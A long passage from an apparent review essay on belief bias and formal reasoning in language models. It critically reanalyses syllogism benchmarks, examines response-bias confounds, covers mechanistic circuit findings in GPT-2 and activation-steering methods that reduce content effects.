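In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models from eight organisations. They adapted 40 base syllogisms from psychology studies and wrote three variants of each. One replaces the nouns with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", another reverses the order of the premises, and the third does both. They told each model that it was an expert in syllogistic reasoning and asked it to answer with a single word,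 "correct" or "incorrect". Each model judged all 160 syllogisms under four styles of prompt and three settings for randomness, for a total of 1,920 judgements per model.

Six models scored above 95%: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.6%), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B (99.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (99.3%), GLM-4.6 (99.0%), Kimi-K2 (96.0%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (95.8%). Five scored below 70%, including Llama 3.2 1B, whose 51.9% was close to chance.

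Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the natural and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99.2% of the time. The two versions have the same form and differ only in their nouns, so this is direct evidence for the view. However, agreement is weak evidence unless the model is also accurate. Llama 3.2 3B answered "incorrect" to almost everything, so its answers matched on 92.1% of the pairs, the same rate as DeepSeek V3.1.

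### Recalculating the belief bias

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as accuracy on belief-consistent problems minus accuracy on belief-violating ones. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap, and the average was 10.8 percentage points (p = 0.028).

The nonsense items distort this average. A conclusion such as "glorps are zimons" is neither believable nor unbelievable, but the researchers had only those two labels and counted the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. They report that 76 of the 160 items are valid, 38 are believable and 82 are belief-consistent. These totals determine how many items fall into each combination of validity and believability.

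| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

The rest of this calculation is not in the paper. A model that answers "incorrect" to everything gets 64 of the 82 belief-consistent items right (78%) and 20 of the 78 belief-violating ones (26%). Its gap is 52 points, although it never looked at the content. More generally, suppose that a model accepts a share *r* of valid arguments and rejects a share *s* of invalid ones, whatever they are about. Its gap is then

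(18*r* + 64*s*)/82 − (58*r* + 20*s*)/78 = 0.524 × (*s* − *r*)

so any model that leans towards "incorrect" appears to have a belief bias, and any model that leans towards "correct" appears to have the reverse. The last column below gives the gap that each model's leaning would produce by itself.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Published gap | Gap expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
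| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2% | 98% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 91% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 42.8% | 100% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 91% | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.5% | 97% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 46% | −13.7 | −24.7 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest published bias, and nearly all of it comes from the model's tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma 3 27B probably has an ordinary belief bias that is hidden by its tendency to answer "correct". Its results suggest a bias against believable conclusions, but that tendency alone should have pushed its gap even lower, to about −25.

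Across all 14 models, the expected gap averages 6.9 points, which leaves about 4 of the published 10.8. This remainder is more consistent across models. It is positive for 12 of them, and the same kind of t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006. A model with only a bias against invented words would also produce it, so it does not measure belief alone. The easiest remedy is to leave out the nonsense items. The 80 natural items are split almost evenly among the four types of problem (18, 20, 20 and 22), and a model that always answers "incorrect" has a gap of only 5 points on them. The CE formula would reduce that gap to zero because it gives the four types equal weight.

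This objection does not undermine the near-zero gaps of the most accurate models, because a leaning towards either answer would cause errors and these models made almost none. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each judged about 1,000 invalid arguments. Accepting even one would have lowered their precision below the published 100.0%, so believable conclusions never led them to accept an invalid argument.

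The other two models above 95%, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, still gave different answers to syllogisms of the same form. Ten of the base syllogisms are invalid arguments for believable conclusions. Counting both premise orders and all 12 settings, Kimi-K2 judged them 240 times in natural words and 240 times in nonsense words. Its published scores imply that it accepted roughly 10% of the natural versions and less than 2% of the nonsense ones. Because the form is the same in both versions, this difference is a content effect, even though the model's accuracy is 96%. Nearly all of DeepSeek V3.1's errors were also on syllogisms it judged correctly in the other wording, but the published figures don't show whether unbelievable conclusions or invented words caused them.

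Ten invalid arguments with believable conclusions is a small sample, and they come from a literature that was probably in the models' training data. Near-perfect scores on such short problems also can't show whether believability has no effect on a model's answers or has an effect that is outweighed by the model's ability to follow logical form. In the second case, the bias could return on arguments that are harder for the model.

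Poddar and colleagues' data do not support their further conclusion that the top models struggle to judge what is plausible. They inferred this because the same answers matched only about 52% of the believability labels. But they had not asked the models about plausibility, and a perfect logician's answers would match exactly 82 of the 160 labels, or 51%.

### A test on which "yes" is always right

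Some recent models also score almost perfectly in Japanese. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2026) compiled 5,000 Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions follow from the premises but contradict common knowledge, and asked models whether each conclusion followed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 99.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-5-nano 98.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 99.6%, or 99.1% with thinking mode on. The older GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, only 7.2%.

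All 5,000 arguments are valid, so the correct answer is always "yes", as Nguyen and colleagues state. A program that always gave that answer would outscore every model on the list. Errors on this set need not come from failures of reasoning, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that they must. The set covers only one of the four combinations of validity and plausibility, and even Flan-PaLM 2, one of the strongly biased models in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, scored 100% on that combination.

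The low scores are just as hard to interpret. An early Japanese model scored 11%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a preference for believable conclusions even when they are invalid. But the set contains no believable conclusions and no invalid arguments, so a model that usually answers "no", whatever the argument, would get the same score.

The researchers also took 100 items that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked them again in different words. GPT-4o got 87% of them right when asked to reason step by step, 76% when warned that the logic might conflict with belief, and 65% when asked more politely. Politeness is unlikely to improve the model's logic, but it could easily make the model more likely to answer "yes", and results on this set can't distinguish better logic from a greater tendency to say "yes".

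Results on a set of mostly invalid arguments show that GPT-5-nano does not just answer "yes". Dong, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano all 256 forms of syllogism, of which they count only 24 as valid. GPT-5-nano judged 97.7% of them correctly when they were written in ordinary words. GPT-5 made one mistake with ordinary words, five with single letters and none with long random strings, but these differences are too small to show that the wording matters. A model that rejected every argument would score 91%.

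Dong and colleagues also asked for a diagram of circles with each verdict. GPT-5 gave the right verdict with a wrong diagram in 6% to 10% of cases. Drawing may be harder for it than judging, but a correct verdict evidently does not guarantee that the model can explain it correctly.

### Which textbook the models follow

A model that follows form could also be using the rules of either traditional or modern logic, which disagree about existential import. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement in *A Syllogistic Probe* to test which rules models apply. They tested the 24 forms that traditional logic accepts, nine of which modern logic rejects. Half of their 9,600 syllogisms are about things that exist and half about things that don't, such as unicorns, in English and Chinese. The main prompt first asked the model whether the terms were empty sets.

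GPT-5 followed modern logic on every item, so its answers to these problems depended only on form. It accepted the 15 undisputed forms and rejected the other nine, in both languages and for both real and imaginary things.

In English, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the nine disputed forms about 3% of the time when they concerned real things and about 96% of the time when they concerned imaginary ones. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were about 20% and 58%. (All four are calculated from the published accuracies.) This is a large content effect, but it is not belief bias, because the models accepted conclusions more readily when they were about things that do not exist. Accepting these forms and rejecting them are both defensible conventions, but a reasoner who goes by form alone has to apply the same one to real and imaginary things.

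GPT-5 does not always follow modern logic either. Dong and colleagues marked answers by traditional logic, so a model that strictly followed modern logic would get nine of the 256 forms wrong and score at most 96.5%. GPT-5 scored between 98% and 100%. Perhaps the request to draw circles made it assume that every category has members. Switching conventions with the task is less worrying than switching with the subject matter, but a researcher who marks a model by the wrong convention will count correct answers as errors.

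The results of Zang and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the earlier scores. Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted over 99% of the undisputed arguments in their English tests, but only 43% of the valid arguments in the tests by Poddar and colleagues. The low score is more likely due to something in the set-up, such as the demand for a one-word answer, than to weak logic.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all date from 2025. There seems to be no published content-effect test of the frontier models released in the second half of 2026, so the claim that those models follow form is an extrapolation. It would also be risky to extend the claim to tasks other than judging validity. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark on revising conclusions when new evidence arrives, reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, although Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed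 it.

### Formalist bias

A model can also follow formal logic where most people would not. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference. They labeled each pattern by whether it is valid in standard formal logic and whether people accept it in everyday life. They then asked models whether each conclusion followed, with "undetermined" as a third option.

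The researchers compared four reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) with three ordinary models instructed to think step by step. The reasoning models were right every time on the four patterns where the two labels agree. The table shows how often each group gave the everyday answer on the other six patterns.

| Example | Textbook | Everyday | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
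|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Reject | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Reject | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Accept | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Invalid | Accept | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | Invalid | Accept | 16.3% | 38.3% |
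| It might be raining, so it might not be | Invalid | Accept | 2.5% | 41.7% |

Ozeki and colleagues define formalist bias as the share of these disputed items on which a model gives the textbook answer, minus the share on which it gives the everyday one. Scores range from 1 (always the textbook answer) to −1 (always the everyday answer). Without special instructions, the reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75, and the ordinary models between −0.14 and −0.45. Two of the reasoning models have an ordinary counterpart built from the same base model, so the later training probably explains much of the difference.

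This score has a weakness like the one in the belief-bias figures. The textbook answer is "no" on 80 of the 120 disputed items, so a model that always said "no" would score 0.33 and one that always said "yes" would score −0.33. A preference for one answer doesn't explain the reasoning models' scores, because they accepted most of the textbook-valid items and rejected most of the others. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.41 with step-by-step instructions, but it accepted about three quarters of the arguments that people are supposed to reject, so its everyday manner is partly a tendency to answer "yes".

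Instructions moved the models close to formal logic, but only part of the way towards everyday judgement. Told to use strict formal logic, all four reasoning models scored at least 0.86. Told to answer as people naturally would, the two versions of GPT-OSS moved to about zero and the other two models to about −0.5. Asking a model to choose the appropriate standard moved Olmo 3.1 Think towards everyday judgement but barely changed GPT-OSS-20B. Ozeki and colleagues describe the control that instructions give as limited. That seems harsh for GPT-OSS-120B, which went from 0.75 to −0.01 because of a sentence or two in the prompt. It is also unclear whether −1 is the right target. The everyday labels are based on the literature and the judgement of annotators trained in logic, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the individual items against what people say.

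### When the textbook answer is a mistake

For the last two patterns in the table, the textbook answer of "no" looks right, and a model that gives it has interpreted the question correctly. Someone who says it might be raining suggests that it might not be, but can add "in fact, it must be" without contradiction. If a speaker can withdraw a conclusion while keeping the premise, the conclusion does not follow from the premise, at least by the definition of validity that applies to syllogisms.

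The cake example is harder. Someone who is told "you may have cake or fruit" and then gets into trouble for taking cake can fairly complain, and linguists have not agreed whether the permission to take cake is part of the sentence's meaning or only suggested by it. A model that follows textbook logic here will misjudge what people have allowed.

The models' answers are hardest to defend on the first pattern, the vacuous conditional. Textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as "either A is false or B is true", so a false A makes the whole conditional true. That definition works well in mathematics, but philosophers have long disputed whether it matches the meaning of "if" in English. Although the reasoning models were asked in plain English whether one statement followed from another, they almost always applied the textbook definition.

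Some rival theories of "if" also make a conditional true when its first half is impossible, as in the blue-car example. A clearer illustration is an item whose first half is false but possible. It starts from the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not in London and concludes that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. The Qwen3 reasoning model translated this into symbols, noted that the false first half made the conditional true, and answered "yes". Its logic was correct, and any error came from the translation from English.

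The second pattern, known as Ross's paradox, is more harmful in combination with other inferences than alone. One of the items begins "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" and concludes that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. This is true but pointless on the textbook reading. But whatever someone ought to do they are also permitted to do, so they may recycle the bottle or incinerate it. By the reasoning that applied to the cake, they may therefore incinerate it. The last step is invalid in textbook logic and the first is wrong by everyday judgement, so a reasoner who keeps to either standard throughout avoids this conclusion, but one who mixes them can reach it. The ordinary models rejected the first step only half the time and accepted the last one 80% of the time.

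## The view that models have a formal procedure mixed with world knowledge

A third view is that language models have a procedure that follows logical form, but their knowledge of the world feeds into the same computation and can change the answer. Researchers have trouble using test scores to distinguish this from the view that reasoning is a matter of degree, because both predict answers that are partly logical and partly biased. The evidence for the third view comes from experiments in which researchers read, and sometimes change, the numbers inside a model while it works on a problem. This requires full access to the model, so the experiments use open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none is a leading commercial system.

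A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers called an activation. The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the activation of the last token determines the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

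### A circuit for "all A are B, all B are C"

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete a syllogism. GPT-2 Medium is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads. They gave it the premises "All A are B. All B are C." and the start of a conclusion, "Therefore, all A are". The model succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B. They tested 90 such arguments with letters, 90 with words and true premises, and 90 with words and a false premise, such as "all people are blond".

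They used activation patching to find the heads that matter. They first ran the model on the original argument. Then they changed the second B to another letter, which breaks the link between the premises and makes B the better answer. Finally, they ran the broken version again with one activation restored from the original run. If this shifts the model back towards C, the restored component carries information that the model needs to reach C.

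Kim and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Heads in the early layers push the model to repeat the first premise. Since "A are" came before B the first time, they favour B again, which is wrong.
2. Four heads in layers 5 to 7 match the second B to the first one, so the model registers that this term has occurred twice.
3. Head 10 of layer 11 carries this information from the second B to the C that follows it. The head lowers the score of whatever letter it reads, in this case B. Kim and colleagues call this middle-term suppression.
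4. Nine "mover" heads carry information about the terms to the last token. Three copy C and one suppresses B, while the other five still favour B. The balance tips towards C.

The circuit therefore corrects a mistake the model has begun to make, and Kim and colleagues note that human experts do not reason this way. When the researchers disabled the circuit's heads by replacing their output with an average, performance fell. When they disabled everything else, performance on the letter problems recovered completely. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "each A is B" instead of "all A are B".

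It is less clear whether the circuit performs logical inference. A crude rule against ending on the word that appeared twice would also favor C over B, whether or not C follows from the premises. The circuit responds to whether the two middle terms match, but so would one that followed this rule. Every unaltered argument in the study was valid, and the experiment did not test whether the model could tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

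Results on other forms support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 forms that are valid without existential import. On four of them, GPT-2 Medium chose the right term at least 60% of the time, and for those four the circuit was necessary and sufficient. On eight forms it did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In three of the four successful forms, the first premise runs from B to A, so there is no "A are B" for the model to repeat. On the four forms in which both premises end in B, such as "no A are B, all C are B, so no A are C", it was right between 4% and 24% of the time. The model seems to have a tendency towards repetition that it can sometimes overcome, rather than a general procedure for syllogisms.

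Kim and colleagues also found this suppression pattern in larger versions of GPT-2, in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.2 1B. Two small Qwen 2.5 models suppress the middle term at a different position, and the two smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern. Further training on argumentative texts left GPT-2 Medium's pattern almost unchanged, which suggests that the circuit comes from the original training. However, the researchers picked the suppression head in each model by hand. The pattern also did not ensure good answers, since Pythia 1B has it but got only 30% of the letter problems right.

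### The heads that carry belief

Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit found with letters on arguments written in words. Disabling it hurt performance whether the premises were true or false, so the model also uses it for familiar content. Keeping only the circuit was enough to maintain performance when the premises were true, but not when one was false. They infer that heads outside the circuit carry world knowledge and contaminate the reasoning, but they did not locate those heads individually.

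The result fits the idea that arguments in words involve more heads, but it does not fit contamination very well. If the other heads only pulled the model towards its beliefs, disabling them should have helped with false premises. But the model did worse without them, so some of them must help it reach the right answer.

A second experiment gives better evidence. In "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are", the choice between B and C should not depend on what A is. Changing A to another letter made no difference on average, but changing the subject word in arguments made of words reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66 (measured as the difference between the two words' raw scores), about three times the original margin. So the model does use associations between particular words where logic gives it no reason to. The effect varied widely (standard deviation 1.27), so in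 a fair number of arguments the change must have made little difference or even helped.

Association with particular words is also not quite the same as belief bias. Llama 3.2 1B and the two Qwen models did better with true premises than with false ones, by 6 to 11 percentage points, but the Pythia models with a working or partly working circuit did better with false premises. Pythia 410M scored 99% on letters, 40% on words with true premises and 51% on words with false ones, so changing from letters to words affected its score far more than the truth of the premises did.

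### Content effects in ten newer models

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked larger models directly whether arguments were valid. They tested ten models from the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families and Google's open Gemma 3 family on syllogisms built from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had to reply at once with "valid" or "invalid", and the content effect score (CE) defined earlier.

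| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 29 | 81 | 93 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 32 | 87 | 99 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 61 | 68 | 98 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97 | 61 | 91 | 97 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 90 | 86 | 92 | 0.063 |
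| Gemma3-4B | 100 | 72 | 68 | 83 | 0.213 |
| Gemma3-12B | 100 | 84 | 77 | 86 | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-27B | 99 | 75 | 82 | 94 | 0.182 |

All ten models showed a content effect in the usual direction. Seven of them did worst on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. By contrast, nearly all of the errors by PaLM 2-L and Flan-PaLM 2 came from accepting invalid arguments. Belief bias can therefore occur both in models that tend to accept arguments and in models that tend to reject them.

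### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to know whether these models represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways. They gave each model two tasks. One was to judge whether a syllogism was valid, and the other was to judge whether a single statement, such as "all evergreens are pines", was true in the real world. They recorded the activation of the last token before the answer, and computed for each layer

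validity vector = mean activation when the model answers "valid" − mean activation when it answers "invalid"

The plausibility vector is the same difference between statements the model classifies as true and those it classifies as false. Each vector points from one answer towards the other in the space of possible activations.

The groups are based on the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the aim is to capture what the model treats as valid. If it accepts the argument that roses are flowers because both have petals, that argument's activation goes into the "valid" average. If the groups were based on the correct labels instead, the vector would describe a distinction the model may not make.

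They then used the vectors to change answers, a technique called steering. They added the validity vector to the model's activation when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". This did almost nothing in the early layers. In some late layers, this single vector reversed nearly every answer, and the plausibility vector did the same for judgements of truth.

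The two directions were also similar. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over the layers where steering worked well, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64 (the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48). As controls, the researchers used two other tasks with two possible answers: judging whether a request was harmful, and judging whether one word names a broader or narrower category than another, as "dog" is broader than "labrador". The similarity of the validity vector to the control vectors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for one task and between −0.12 and −0.17 for the other.

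Next they swapped the vectors. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed most judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where more than 75% of answers changed. In the exception, Qwen3-4B, about half did. This shows that the shared part of the vectors affects the answer. But the finding is not fully independent of the similarity result. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 0.6, adding one moves the activation 60% as far in the other's direction as adding the other would, which may well be enough to change the answer.

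Models with more similar vectors also had larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, about half of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. For the same style of prompt, when similarity was 0.1 higher, CE was about 0.056 higher on average (p = 0.017). The 95% confidence interval is 0.010 to 0.101, so the relationship could be almost negligible or nearly twice as strong as the estimate. The 57 points come from only ten models in three families.

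### Steering away from plausibility

If a model confuses two tasks, pushing it towards the right one may help. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for all the validity problems, subtracted the average for all the truth problems, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations while it judged arguments. The CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. These are best-case results, because they tried five multipliers on these two models and picked the layer that worked best for each.

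For Qwen2.5-32B, overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. This is the average over the four types of problem, so together with CE it determines the accuracy on belief-consistent and belief-violating problems. Accuracy on belief-violating problems rose from 64% to about 79%, but accuracy on belief-consistent problems fell from 99% to about 86%. The intervention removed a cue that gave the right answer half of the time, leaving the model with a mediocre ability to judge form.

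Qwen3-14B appears to have improved from 86.54% to 96.70%, which would mean a real gain in reasoning. But the second figure may be a copying error and needs checking, because the paper's main results give the same figure for this model when it reasons step by step.

Adding the same vector to every argument also can't remove the model's knowledge of a particular conclusion. More likely, it changes which question the later layers answer. If so, the models had part of the right answer available and were partly answering the wrong question, which fits the third view quite well.

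### How much of the overlap is a shared "yes"

"Valid" and "true" both express approval of a statement, so the two vectors might be similar because each contains a general direction for "yes, that is right", and not because the models confuse logic with fact. The control tasks rule out some versions of this explanation, since they also offered two answers and the task about categories used the same nouns. But "harmless" and the name of a broader category do not approve a statement in the way that "true" does, so the controls do not rule out a shared direction for approval.

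Other work on such vectors suggests that the similarity Bertolazzi and colleagues measured could depend on how their two prompts asked for a verdict. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a standard difference vector captured whether a text is an answer, and was much worse at separating correct from incorrect answers than a vector built for that purpose. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that directions for truth change with the layer and the type of task, and that instructing a model to judge correctness changes them significantly.

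Grouping arguments by the model's own answers also leaves plausibility unbalanced between the groups. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it classified as invalid. A difference between these groups will therefore include some plausibility even if the model represents validity and plausibility separately. The imbalance is larger in models with larger content effects, so it could by itself produce some of the correlation between similarity and CE.

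This imbalance cannot explain most of the overlap. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, the two groups were nearly balanced (53% and 49% plausible), and across the ten models the vectors were about as similar as before. But the content effect mostly disappeared with step-by-step reasoning, so similar vectors are evidently not enough to produce the bias. A general direction for "yes" would also stay the same whether or not the model was biased.

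*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses a method that could help settle the matter. For each of many questions, it takes the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no", and splits it into a part shared with questions from other subjects and a part specific to that question. If the validity and plausibility vectors stayed similar after the shared part was removed from both, that would be good evidence that the model confuses logic with fact. A simpler check would be to ask whether an argument is flawed, so that "yes" means invalid. If the overlap comes from saying yes, the direction from invalid to valid should now point away from "true".

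### The unstated assumption about existence

The prompts that Bertolazzi and colleagues used don't mention existential import, although some of the syllogisms marked valid need it. They ask only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. (One of the extra prompts used in the regression asks about "logical soundness", which is worse, because in philosophy a sound argument must also have true premises.)

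Of the 27 pairs of premises that support a conclusion, five support one only if we assume the categories have members. Several other pairs support both a conclusion that needs this assumption and one that doesn't, and the researchers picked one conclusion at random. If they picked evenly from all the valid conclusions, about 31% of the syllogisms marked valid depend on the assumption.

This makes the accuracies hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain the content effect. A model that strictly followed modern logic would reject these arguments whether their conclusions were plausible or not, so the losses in accuracy would roughly cancel in the CE. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, so it was not following modern logic in those cases. If it switched to modern logic when the conclusion was implausible, that would itself be a content effect. The vectors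 are even less likely to be affected, because they depend on the model's answers and not on how anyone marked them.

### Conditional steering

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the bias without first explaining it. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Using simple classifiers trained on the activations, they found information about both validity and plausibility, most clearly in the third quarter of the layers, so they intervened there.

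Their basic steering vector is the average activation when a model answers correctly minus the average when it answers wrongly. They multiplied it by a number α and added the result to the activation for every argument. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6%, but no value of α helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B.

Negative values of α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values generally improved it on invalid ones. If the vector pointed towards better reasoning, a positive α should have helped on both kinds and a negative one should have hurt. A fixed α therefore mostly changes how readily the model answers "valid".

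That led to conditional steering, in which the direction depends on the argument. The most effective version, K-CAST, works as follows:

1. Store the activations for a set of training arguments, each with a label saying whether it is valid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations most similar to its own.
3. Take a majority vote of their labels.
4. Push the model towards "valid" or "invalid" according to the vote.

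K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%, and the claim that the method improves accuracy by up to 15 points comes from this result. Accuracy stayed at 85.3% on Qwen 2.5 3B, the only other model for which the paper reports K-CAST results.

The gain on Llama is large, but K-CAST has to decide whether an argument is valid before it can steer, and much of the gain may come from the vote that makes this decision. Valentino and colleagues do not report how accurate the vote is on its own. If it is right about 93% of the time, the model adds very little. An accurate vote would still show that the activations contain information about validity that the model fails to use in its answer. But the training and test arguments come from the same list of forms, so the stored neighbours may just be arguments of the same form as the one being tested. Leaving some forms out of the training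 set would show whether the activations represent validity more generally.

The study's content effect score averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so it is not comparable with the CE in the table above. If each gap counts as a positive number, a model that always answers "valid" and one that judges purely by plausibility both score 50 out of 100. A lower score can therefore mean less belief bias or just a more even use of the two answers.

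The researchers also chose the α with the highest ratio of accuracy to this score, which can favor a less accurate model. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples, the α they chose reduced its accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%.

Valentino and colleagues measured side effects for the basic method with a fixed α, but not for K-CAST. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased by 2% to 4% in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and by 9% to 12% in Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama gained 4 points and Qwen gained 3, while Gemma fell from 62% to 52%. None of the three improved on a test of cases where formal logic and sensible inference give different answers, and two got slightly worse.

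### Steering towards the abstract version

Replacing an argument's content words with letters leaves only its form. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to get the same result inside the model, without rewriting the argument. They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with versions in letters and recorded a model's activations for both. Then they trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the activations for the letter version from those for the English version.

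At inference, the model processes each argument twice. On the first pass, the Abstractors in five or six middle layers predict the abstract activations. On the second, the method blends these predictions into the model's activations, with a weight that increases from the start of the syllogism to the end.

The main measure is accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy gap between belief-consistent and belief-violating problems. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 30 points would score 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Steering raised the average score of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 58% to 97% in English. Mistral 7B gained the most, going from 30% to 96%. Fine-tuning three of the models on the task, which changes their parameters permanently, gave similar results.

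The Abstractors learned only from English but also helped in other languages. The average score rose from 48% to 86% in French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and from 52% to 68% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. What the Abstractors detect in the activations therefore does not depend entirely on English words. This is some of the better evidence that the models represent the form of an argument at all.

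However, the method probably does more than remove content. If that were all it did, a steered model should do about as well on familiar arguments as the unsteered model does on arguments written with letters. All six steered models did better than that in English, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. The training probably explains this. For each familiar argument, the researchers chose an abstract target with the same validity that the model had judged correctly. If the model had misjudged the letter version of the argument, they used a different abstract argument. They also trained the Abstractor to stay away from targets with the opposite validity. The Abstractors therefore learned something about which answer is right as well as how to remove content.

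An extra experiment by Maraia and colleagues supports this interpretation. They trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the correct label to choose between them. Accuracy in the six better-resourced languages rose to about 100%. An Abstractor chosen this way can evidently pass the correct answer to the model, so high accuracy after steering is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer itself.

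The side effects were moderate at the steering strengths that worked best, where perplexity rose by no more than 5%, but stronger steering raised it by over 10%. Steering also lowered scores on factual questions in subjects such as geography and biology, as expected from a method that suppresses content. Scores on formal logic and abstract algebra fell less, but on average they did not improve, so the large gains on syllogisms did not carry over to other formal problems. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the steering off for factual tasks, but this is harder when an argument needs both facts and logic, as most arguments outside a test do.

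## Whether abstract problems are easier or harder than familiar ones

Replacing familiar words with letters should help a model when its beliefs would mislead it, and the steering method of Maraia and colleagues relies on this. But the replacement also removes any knowledge that would have helped. In most studies that tested all three kinds of problem, models did best on familiar problems where belief gives the right answer, worst on familiar problems where it gives the wrong one, and in between on abstract problems. This order has exceptions, and the most accurate recent models make too few mistakes on short arguments to show any order.

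### One argument in four versions

The four arguments below share one valid form, which does not depend on existential import.

| Version | Argument | Probability of "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | All roses are plants. Some flowers are roses. So some flowers are plants. | 81% |
| Counterfactual | All roses are fish. Some flowers are roses. So some flowers are fish. | 32% |
| Nonsense | All blims are torfs. Some quands are blims. So some quands are torfs. | 70% |
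| Letters | All A are B. Some C are A. So some C are B. | 70% |

The last column continues the earlier calculation about an invented model that judges form correctly 70% of the time. Belief plays no part in abstract arguments, so it stays at 70%. In the calculation, 90% of conclusions that follow are believable, as are 50% of those that do not. A believable conclusion therefore multiplies the odds of "valid" by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, raising them from 2.33 to 4.2, or a probability of 81%. An unbelievable conclusion lowers the probability to 32%, as before.

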